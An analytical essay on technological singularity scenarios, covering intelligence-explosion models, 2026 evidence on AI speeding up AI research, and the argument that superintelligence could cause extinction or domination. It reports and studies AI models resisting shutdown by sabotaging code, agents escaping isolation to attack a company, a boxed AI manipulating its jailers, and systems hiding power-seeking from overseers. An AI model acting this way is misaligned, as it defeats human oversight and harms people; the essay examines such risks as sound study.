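# Symbiosis, Domination and Extinction in Models of the Technological Singularity

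## What a technological singularity is and what human agency would mean after it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or direct. The word comes from physics, where a singularity is a point, such as the centre of a black hole, at which ordinary quantities become infinite or undefined. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, used the word this way in the 1950s, when his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him speaking of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

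Writers on the subject disagree about what would happen to people after a singularity. Some expect humans and machines to form a lasting partnership, or even merge into one kind of being. Others expect one side to rule the other, and others expect humans to die out. These outcomes differ in whether people survive, whether they benefit and whether they keep control, so they do not form a single scale from good to bad. A future that provides one of these things may take away another. People could, for example, live longer and more comfortably than anyone does today under a power they have no means of resisting.

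### Three meanings of the word

Most later writers start from an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Most writers today prefer the term superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

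Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but drew a different conclusion from it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster than we do would be to us roughly what we are to other animals. Vinge said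 he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Good's claim is about the growth of machines, while Vinge's is about the limits of human foresight. Vinge's horizon makes more sense as a limit on predicting the details of life after the singularity than as a limit on predicting anything about it. The literal reading would rule out every forecast, including optimistic ones, and Vinge did not adopt it, since he went on to discuss extinction, servitude and benign treatment. A chess novice cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can foresee who will win, and anyone who predicts symbiosis, domination or extinction is likewise claiming to foresee the outcome without the steps that lead to it.

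A third meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, a view associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) groups his "law of accelerating returns" with other attempts to bring biological, cultural and technological evolution under one law. Kurzweil's best-known measure is the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and he expects people to merge with the technology as this number grows. Such growth does not require an ultraintelligent machine. Exponential growth alone is also not enough for a singularity, because an exponential curve has no special point and looks steep ahead and flat behind from anywhere on it. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence is coming, but denies that this will be a break with the past. He argues that, on a cosmic scale,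 this step need matter no more than earlier ones.

Many authors conflate the meanings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events. Eden proposes that every careful account contains superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. That describes the literature reasonably well, but it obscures how easily some of the three could occur without the others. An intelligence explosion could follow a path that people foresaw quite well, and ordinary technical progress could exceed people's ability to predict it even without superintelligence.

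### Thinking machines or amplified people

Eden also distinguishes a singularity of artificial intelligence, in which the superintelligence is a machine separate from us, from a singularity of amplified human intelligence, in which people become superintelligent by joining their biology to technology. This second distinction does more to shape what writers expect. Eden observes that writers usually present the first kind as a threat to human existence and the second as transcendence, and he blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing the two.

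Part of the contrast between extinction and integration comes from writers' starting assumptions, which are not evidence about what would happen. If a writer assumes the new intelligence is separate from humanity, the natural question is what it will do to us, and extinction is one possible answer. Integration is almost assumed from the start when a writer treats the new intelligence as a growth of humanity itself.

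Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close human-computer interfaces, and biology. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, and he hoped it would also be safer. But one of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with a core of "fang and talon". He still recommended amplification research because it might give people more options, but he didn't claim it was safe.

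### When growth feeds on itself

Good's argument has a gap in it. A machine that can design a better machine may need a month or a century to do it, and the improvement may be large or tiny. A simple equation shows what is missing:

dI/dt = k · I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant. The exponent p expresses how strongly the intelligence already reached speeds up the next gain. Each doubling of I takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

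| p | Growth rate as I rises | First four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Falls | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Rises | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

With p at one half, intelligence keeps growing without limit, but the tenth doubling takes about 23 years. With p at exactly 1, the growth is exponential. With p at 2, the doubling times add up to two years, so in the equation I becomes infinite at the end of the second year. The same happens at some finite date for any p above 1. No real machine would get there, because some shortage, perhaps of chips or power, would change the equation well before that date.

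In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that research normally meets diminishing returns. People find the easy ideas first, and each further improvement takes more effort, so anyone who predicts runaway growth needs unusually good evidence that AI will be the exception. Evidence from other industries supports his objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the flow of new ideas by well under 1%. In the equation, this means that p is below 1, and steady progress takes an ever larger research effort.

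The reply is that AI can supply the effort. A better AI system can do AI research, whereas a better strain of wheat can't breed plants. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split p into two parts. The first is the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones. The second is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms and how strongly algorithmic progress responds to more capable AI. Diminishing returns keep the first part below 1, but they don't determine whether the total exceeds 1, the threshold above which growth accelerates by itself. If the first part were 0.4, for example, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6.

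Bottlenecks then raise Thorstad's worry again. The loop weakens if research is still limited by human judgement, computing power for experiments or good data. Suppose that training a model takes two processes of equal cost and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt and think spurts are likely. They also allow for loops with the opposite effect, in which AI earns money that buys more computing power.

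One problem with the equation is that intelligence has no natural unit, and changing the scale changes p. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid this by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which they measure by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level.

### The evidence in late 2026

In September 2026 two leading AI companies published measurements of how much of their own research AI now does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once, and very little of the agents'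 output was high-level planning. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's main figure, which concerns its Claude models. Both companies were measuring themselves, and OpenAI conceded that the measures easiest to collect, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them.

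AI agents can do a lot of research work without making growth self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far AI was from a self-sustaining loop, in which better models speed up the research that improves them. In their data, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had each roughly tripled every year, so efficiency grew about one for one with inputs. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimated that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point then has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold speed-up from models that scored 16 points above those of early 2025, which comes to 9% per point. That is at most about three-fifths of the required gain, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.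 They call the calculation very rough, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, which an average over the whole period would hide.

Newer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs some of the economists behind that calculation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused this. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, an uncertain figure, and found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models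 improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, relays that complaint and another, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' abilities. The second complaint matters for the equation because self-sustaining growth means that progress would keep accelerating with outside inputs held fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were not fixed. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with p above 1, but also with p below 1 and much higher spending.

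Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the more alarming view. She thinks Anthropic has already met a threshold in its safety policy, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but saw only the public report. She writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

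In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam disputes the benchmarks themselves. He argues from OpenAI's and Google's workplace data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. His point and METR's can both be true, because METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues had already described how abilities that are easy to check might accelerate while broader ones lag. An explosion confined to such tasks would fall short of superintelligence. The public evidence seems to show that the loop Good described now exists and is getting stronger, but no one has shown that it can run on its own.

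### Four parts of human agency

If it does come to run on its own, human agency will be easier to examine in four parts, any of which a person can have without the others. Asking only whether humans would stay "in control" is too blunt, since hardly anyone controls much of the world now.

Part of human agency is acting on your own reasons. A woman who changes her mind because an adviser gave her a good argument still does this. She does not if the adviser swayed her with a phrase that reliably moves people like her, and would have used it for any conclusion. The more capable the adviser is compared with her, the harder it is for her to tell which happened.

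People have collective influence if what they want, taken together, changes what happens. They exert it by voting, working, buying and refusing to cooperate. Everyone in a society might think freely and still have no effect on its direction. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. But those people are the staff of one company, not humanity as a whole, and OpenAI itself calls for democratic governance of the technology. Vinge saw a version of this problem in 1993. He proposed software that would help teams work almost as a single organism, but warned that in politics it would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

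Human agency can also mean freedom from a power that can overrule you at will. Philosophers call the lack of this freedom domination, and it exists even when the power is never used, as with a kind master who never interferes. Good's proviso that the machine be docile addresses this concern, but Vinge doubted that anyone could satisfy it. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Strict built-in rules would not help much either, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would build the version without them.

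The last part is the ability to leave. It may protect people who have lost every vote, as long as they have somewhere else to go and a tolerable life there. For example, a right to live without advanced AI is of little use where AI systems run the farms, clinics and courts.

Each of these comes in degrees and can be shared unequally. Nobody has all four in full today, so the test for a future is how people's position in it compares with their position now, and whether they could recover what they had lost.

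### Four imagined worlds

Four invented futures show how survival and agency come apart.

In the shared city, machines do most of the science and run most of the economy. Elected bodies can halt or redirect them, and have done so twice, though with some losses. Advisers have to show their reasoning. Several regions have chosen to live with little AI, and they get by.

In the reserve, people are healthy, long-lived and busy. They hold elections and give orders to machines, which carry out the orders that don't affect anything important. Vinge included something close to this among his best hopes. He thought unaltered humans might be treated benignly and even have "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

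On the dead planet, a machine system pursued some project that needed the land, the energy and eventually the air. Nobody is left.

In the scenario where people choose the change, they alter their bodies and minds step by step over three centuries, for reasons they have debated and understood. Anyone may refuse, and for a long time many do. Most of the refusers' grandchildren choose to change, until no biological humans remain and the altered people govern themselves.

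| | Agency kept | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | The shared city | The reserve |
| **Humans do not survive** | The chosen change | The dead planet |

Chosen change is the disputable entry. It would move up a row for anyone who counts the altered descendants as human, but some readers may doubt that they are the same people and ask whose agency lasted.

Symbiosis, domination and extinction do not form a single scale from best to worst, because they describe different things. "Symbiosis" describes how two kinds of being live together, "domination" describes who can overrule whom, and "extinction" describes whether one of them still exists. The reserve is both a symbiosis and a case of domination. Humans and machines live there in a close and lasting association from which the humans at least gain a great deal, but the machines can set aside any human decision they like.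 Ranking the worlds by human welfare does not solve the problem, since the reserve might well beat the shared city on health, comfort and length of life, and a survey might find its residents happier.

Those residents' lack of control would become apparent only if the machines' plans changed. If the machines came to want the land for something else, the reserve could become the dead planet, and the residents could not prevent it by voting, striking or leaving.

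## The argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction

According to the standard argument that humans would go extinct, a superintelligence would almost certainly find another use for the reserve's land, and nobody could stop it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro added a central part of the argument in 2008, when he claimed that advanced AI systems would develop the same basic drives whatever their designers built them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a title they mean literally.

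The argument has six premises:

1. People build a superintelligence that pursues goals.
2. Intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so the system's goals need not be good ones (orthogonality).
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to survive, gain resources and gain power (instrumental convergence).
4. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
5. A superintelligence that sought power against people's wishes could defeat them.
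6. Once it had defeated them, they would die.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, although extinction might still come about in some other way.

Whether anyone can build a superintelligence soon depends largely on whether AI research becomes self-sustaining. The extinction argument also requires the system to pursue goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a superintelligence couldn't play chess or manage people's finances without wanting anything. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks developers will probably have strong incentives to build systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do, because such systems would be useful for so many tasks. He gives a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak, perhaps because collections of specialised tools could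 do the same things.

### Any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that nothing in the nature of intelligence favours some goals over others. Gallow illustrates it with an arbitrarily intelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Carlsmith's example is a program designed to lose at chess, which would get better at losing as its intelligence grew and would not come to realise that it ought to be winning.

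Some people reply that morality is objective and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise it and act on it. The chess program suggests that a system can know what people mean by "good" without caring about it, so intelligence alone is no reason to expect good goals. But orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. Even if every goal can in principle go with great intelligence, the methods people actually use might nearly always produce decent goals. Gallow notes that training a system for a task seems more likely to make it want to do that task than to give it a desire picked at random from all conceivable ones.

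### Why most goals would favour power

Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Omohundro and Bostrom both also expect such a system to preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom adds developing technology. The machine would not have to be ambitious or resent its makers to do any of this, because power helps with goals as different as winning chess games and curing diseases.

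Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They used a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose the agent can either enter shutdown, which it can never leave, or enter a room with two states, in either of which it can stay forever. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. A patient agent that maximises reward therefore avoids shutdown under two-thirds of the assignments. If the room had 99 such states, the agent would avoid shutdown under 99% of the assignments.

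Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the two-state room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

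Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with only the states' names changed, then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour the state with more options as favour the other. Under similar conditions, keeping options open is best for most reward functions, and patient agents tend to avoid shutdown.

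The proof covers only agents that choose perfectly in finite models. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended it to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers. Neither result concerns people directly. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but conceded that they had no formal account of when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

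Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorem doesn't adequately support the extinction argument, since avoiding shutdown falls far short of conquering the world. He also doubts that counting reward functions is informative, and illustrates the problem with an extra region he calls Dreamland. It contains a great many connected states, in each of which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave. Since Dreamland offers the most options, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents behaved that way, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. A more sensible agent would treat these states as much the same, and then we could infer little from the number of states in a region about what the agent will do, including whether it will accept shutdown.

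Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that developers try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random. Their theorem shows that a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown must deliberately aim for that, but it doesn't show how hard it is to achieve.

### What a randomly chosen desire would lead to

Gallow grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, assumes that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He finds that she tends to favour choices that leave less to luck, preserve her current desires, or give her more options later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

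The tendency to keep later choices open comes from the same arithmetic as in Turner's model. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She is as likely as not to prefer the first prize to any given later one, but she is unlikely to prefer it to all of them, so she will probably wait.

Gallow then shows that this is not the same as a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with the roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play it. Her other leanings don't clearly threaten people either. Exterminating humanity might leave a lot to chance, because humanity's response is uncertain, and a world without people might offer her fewer decisions.

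Even when Sia leans towards an act, she may be unlikely to do it. People who choose a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

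This objection is strong against deriving extinction from rationality and ignorance alone, but weaker against the claim that particular kinds of goal are dangerous. Gallow's example of a harmless goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and Sia would be foolish to delay that by gathering resources. But a system that wanted to produce as much of something as it could, for as long as it could, would have a use for all the land and electricity available. The extinction argument therefore depends on there being a reason to expect a superintelligence to have open-ended goals of this kind.

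Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they bring until we know what the agent wants. A general who wants to conquer and a scientist who wants to publish, for example, would disagree about which job is more powerful. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a poor guide to what most agents will do, but a better guide to what agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power will do. A superintelligence might be such an agent, so this qualification helps Bostrom.

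Thorstad's remaining worry is how far an agent would go to gain power. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A superintelligence with similar scruples could find power extremely useful and still not take it from anyone. It would take power from people only if it cared very little about what happened to them, and that depends on its training.

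### Whether training produces the intended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than build them, adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right without knowing what the numbers represent. Their main analogy is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. The humans it produced enjoyed sweet food and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An observer of early humans could not have predicted this from the selection pressure alone. They think a superintelligence would likewise want things that accompanied good behaviour in training but led to very different results once it had new options.

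Researchers have seen small versions of this problem for years, and Thorstad collects several. An agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned the goal of collecting keys. The problem appeared only in new surroundings where keys were plentiful, when the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

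Thorstad thinks these examples don't support a fear of extinction. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is, strictly speaking, misaligned, but it endangers no one. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so highly that it outweighs disempowerment. The bucket and keys examples involve very simple agents, whereas modern language models understand human morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right reasons.

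That test is weak evidence, because a system that wanted to disempower people would give the same answer. As Thorstad himself notes elsewhere in the paper, such a system would have every incentive to hide what it wanted. A system can also know what people value without sharing those values, as with the program that loses at chess. Language models do make one old fear less plausible, that a superintelligence would carry out a badly worded order because it misunderstood what people meant.

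Punishing bad behaviour may not solve the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often leads to useful results, which developers reward. If they also penalise the power-seeking they notice, a system could learn to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is checking.

Evidence from recent models supports both camps to some extent. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, report that in May 2025 advanced OpenAI models sabotaged code meant to stop them, and call this a clear case of insubordination. The behaviour does not establish that much. Omohundro's reasoning would predict it, but models would also behave this way if training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly.

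A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

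These agents worked together and went well beyond what anyone had permitted, for something as trivial as a test. This is instrumental convergence in a real system with real victims, which makes the bucket and the keys harder to dismiss as quirks of toy programs. But METR described a narrow aim, and nothing in its description suggests that the agents were pursuing lasting power over people, which is the degree of misalignment Thorstad asks for evidence of.

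### Whether a superintelligence would win

Carlsmith explains why a system with bad goals would be worse than other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable system that sought power would work against the people who wanted to contain it. He is more careful with the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate now lies in human hands, supposedly because humans are cleverer. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the systems they build.

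In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before it has much effect. They also think intelligence confers less power than the extinction argument assumes, because what a system can do depends on the access and tools people give it, and because people who use AI become more capable too. They argue that people can restrict access, monitor systems and protect likely targets through ordinary engineering, without solving alignment first.

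The usual reply is that slow adoption limits how fast AI changes hospitals and factories, but not how fast a system acts on its own. The Hugging Face attack began inside a developer's test, before any customer was involved. If AI is already speeding up AI research at the leading companies, a large gap in ability could open there before the rest of the economy adopts the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this gap would still not amount to control of farms, power grids and armies. A superintelligence would need time and many willing or deceived helpers to gain that control. How much time it would need is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument, and neither side has a good way to measure it.

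Carlsmith describes a world in which failures get worse over years while people watch, so his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Safer systems may cost more or do less, so cautious developers fall behind careless ones. Some systems may also behave well long after release because open defiance is still too risky, and defy people only once other failures have weakened those who would stop them.

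Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that hardly any discussed the material and social conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment or politics. Most of them present AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep rising. Many also treat humans and machines as rivals, or assume that machines will become conscious. Bareis and colleagues also object to calculating probabilities of existential risk, because the numbers make speculation look precise and give authority to whoever calculated them.

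Their complaint about material conditions is fair against the premise that a superintelligence would win, which tends to rest on intelligence alone. The standard argument requires a system to plan but not to feel anything, so their complaint about consciousness does not affect it. Their sample also omits the most influential texts, because they reviewed only journal articles and the debate takes place mostly in books, reports and blogs. Carlsmith's report, for instance, discusses commercial incentives and possible responses by governments and companies at length.

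### Why defeat might mean death

A system could take control of the world and leave people alive, as in the reserve scenario, so defenders of the argument offer three separate reasons to expect extinction.

One reason a superintelligence might cause human extinction is that people and their surroundings are made of useful material. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". More plausibly, the system would seek resources that people need to live, such as farmland, water and energy. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture.

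People might also die as a side effect, even if the system had no wish to harm them. A large enough industry would give off enough waste heat to make the Earth too hot for people. Humans have similarly driven many species extinct without wishing them harm, for example by clearing the forests they lived in.

Finally, the system might eliminate people because they are potential rivals. A defeated population would still include engineers who had built one superintelligence and could build another with different goals. Bostrom makes this point more generally, describing people as possible threats as well as resources.

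The main reply is that sparing people would take very few resources. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system able to use the resources of the solar system could leave the planet alone and give up almost nothing. Soares argued about this online in 2023 with Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano thought that even a very slight concern for people would therefore be enough to save them. Humans often care a little about weaker creatures, and a system that had learned from human writing and feedback might well do the same. Soares answered that a slight concern could easily be misdirected, because a system might care a little about countless things, and only a few of them would be satisfied by living people in a tolerable condition. Yudkowsky later added that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger eighty dollars just because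 it is a tiny share of the fortune.

Both sides have a point, but about different stages of a system's expansion. Sparing people would take little from a system that already commands the solar system. It may take much more at the start, when the system has only the Earth to work with, people can still fight back, and leaving them room would slow everything down. A system with very slight concern for people might kill billions in that period and protect whoever was left. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance that AI systems take over and an 11% chance that most people die as a result, which implies mass death in about half of takeovers.

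That seems a fairer summary of the evidence than near certainty in either direction. A superintelligence could have real reasons to kill people, but they depend on its goals and on how it takes over. Its reasons to spare them depend on a small amount of goodwill that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If a few million people survived, in the ruins or on a protected island, the result would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

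### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith broke his version of the argument into six steps and estimated the probability that each would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
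| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is right and gives the figure of about 5% that Carlsmith published in 2021. He also condensed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising either of the 40% steps to 80% would produce such a change.

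Small differences in the probabilities assigned to the steps make a large difference to the conclusion. Someone who gave each of the six steps 90% would get 53%, while 99% for each step would give 94%. A person who is nearly certain of the conclusion, as Yudkowsky and Soares are, therefore has to be nearly certain of every step or reject this way of dividing up the question. Carlsmith's own lowest and highest plausible values gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

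This method could produce an estimate that is too low or too high. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so adding steps pushes the result down. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If developers had already released systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, precautions would have failed badly, and the next step should look likelier than it does today. Catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower bound if the individual figures are right. But there are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. Carlsmith admits that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses this with are friends who are already worried.

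Bareis and colleagues would probably see the table as false precision. It is more useful for showing where people disagree. Thorstad and Carlsmith differ mainly over whether safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would assign their lowest probabilities to damage growing into a total loss of power. A reader who rejects all of Carlsmith's figures can still use the steps to find out which one matters most to them.

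The sum also includes outcomes other than extinction. Carlsmith's last step is that a permanent loss of human power would ruin humanity's long-term prospects, which could be true even if everyone stayed alive. If most people die in about half of takeovers, as Christiano's figures imply, Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of disempowerment gives about a 2.7% chance of mass death.

Surveys have a similar ambiguity. In the largest one that El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite, published in 2024, between 37.8% and 51.4% of 2,778 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such outcomes can include futures in which people survive without any power, so these aren't estimates of the chance that everyone dies. The researchers also answered well before the Hugging Face attack, and being good at building AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting.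 Still, the survey shows that serious worry about catastrophe is common in the field.

### When people could still act

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people can affect the outcome only before anyone switches on a superintelligence. They can build it or refuse to, and their book calls for an international halt. Afterwards, votes and strikes would have no effect and there would be nowhere to escape to, so even people who had chosen to live without advanced AI would die with everyone else.

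Carlsmith expects people to have more chances to respond, because some failures along the way would do serious damage but leave people able to withdraw a system, change how they train the next one or agree on rules. He gives a 40% probability that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity permanently. That estimate depends partly on how well he thinks people would use these chances. Each time they failed to respond, their institutions could be weaker and the AI systems more capable when they next had to act.

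Carlsmith thinks it may eventually be right for humans to share power with AI systems, but he objects to humans losing it by accident, before they understand the alternatives well enough to choose. For now, the few companies that train the most capable systems mostly make that choice, with some influence from governments and investors.

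## Domination by machines, or by people who control them

A superintelligence that spared people would still have power over them. Minsky remarked in 1970 that computers in control might, with luck, "keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea, saying people would want to be the family pet and be looked after all the time. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) cites both remarks. People who dislike the prospect can accept that a pet may be comfortable and still object to what its owner could do.

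Writers have described three kinds of domination. Machines might dominate people, some people might use machines to dominate others, or people might dominate machines.

### A power that nobody has to use

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a power might matter even if it is never used. He takes the idea of domination from ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant a slave's dependence on a master's will, however much freedom the master allowed. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, mislead you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her talk freely at election time, so she can say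 what she likes only because her employer permits it.

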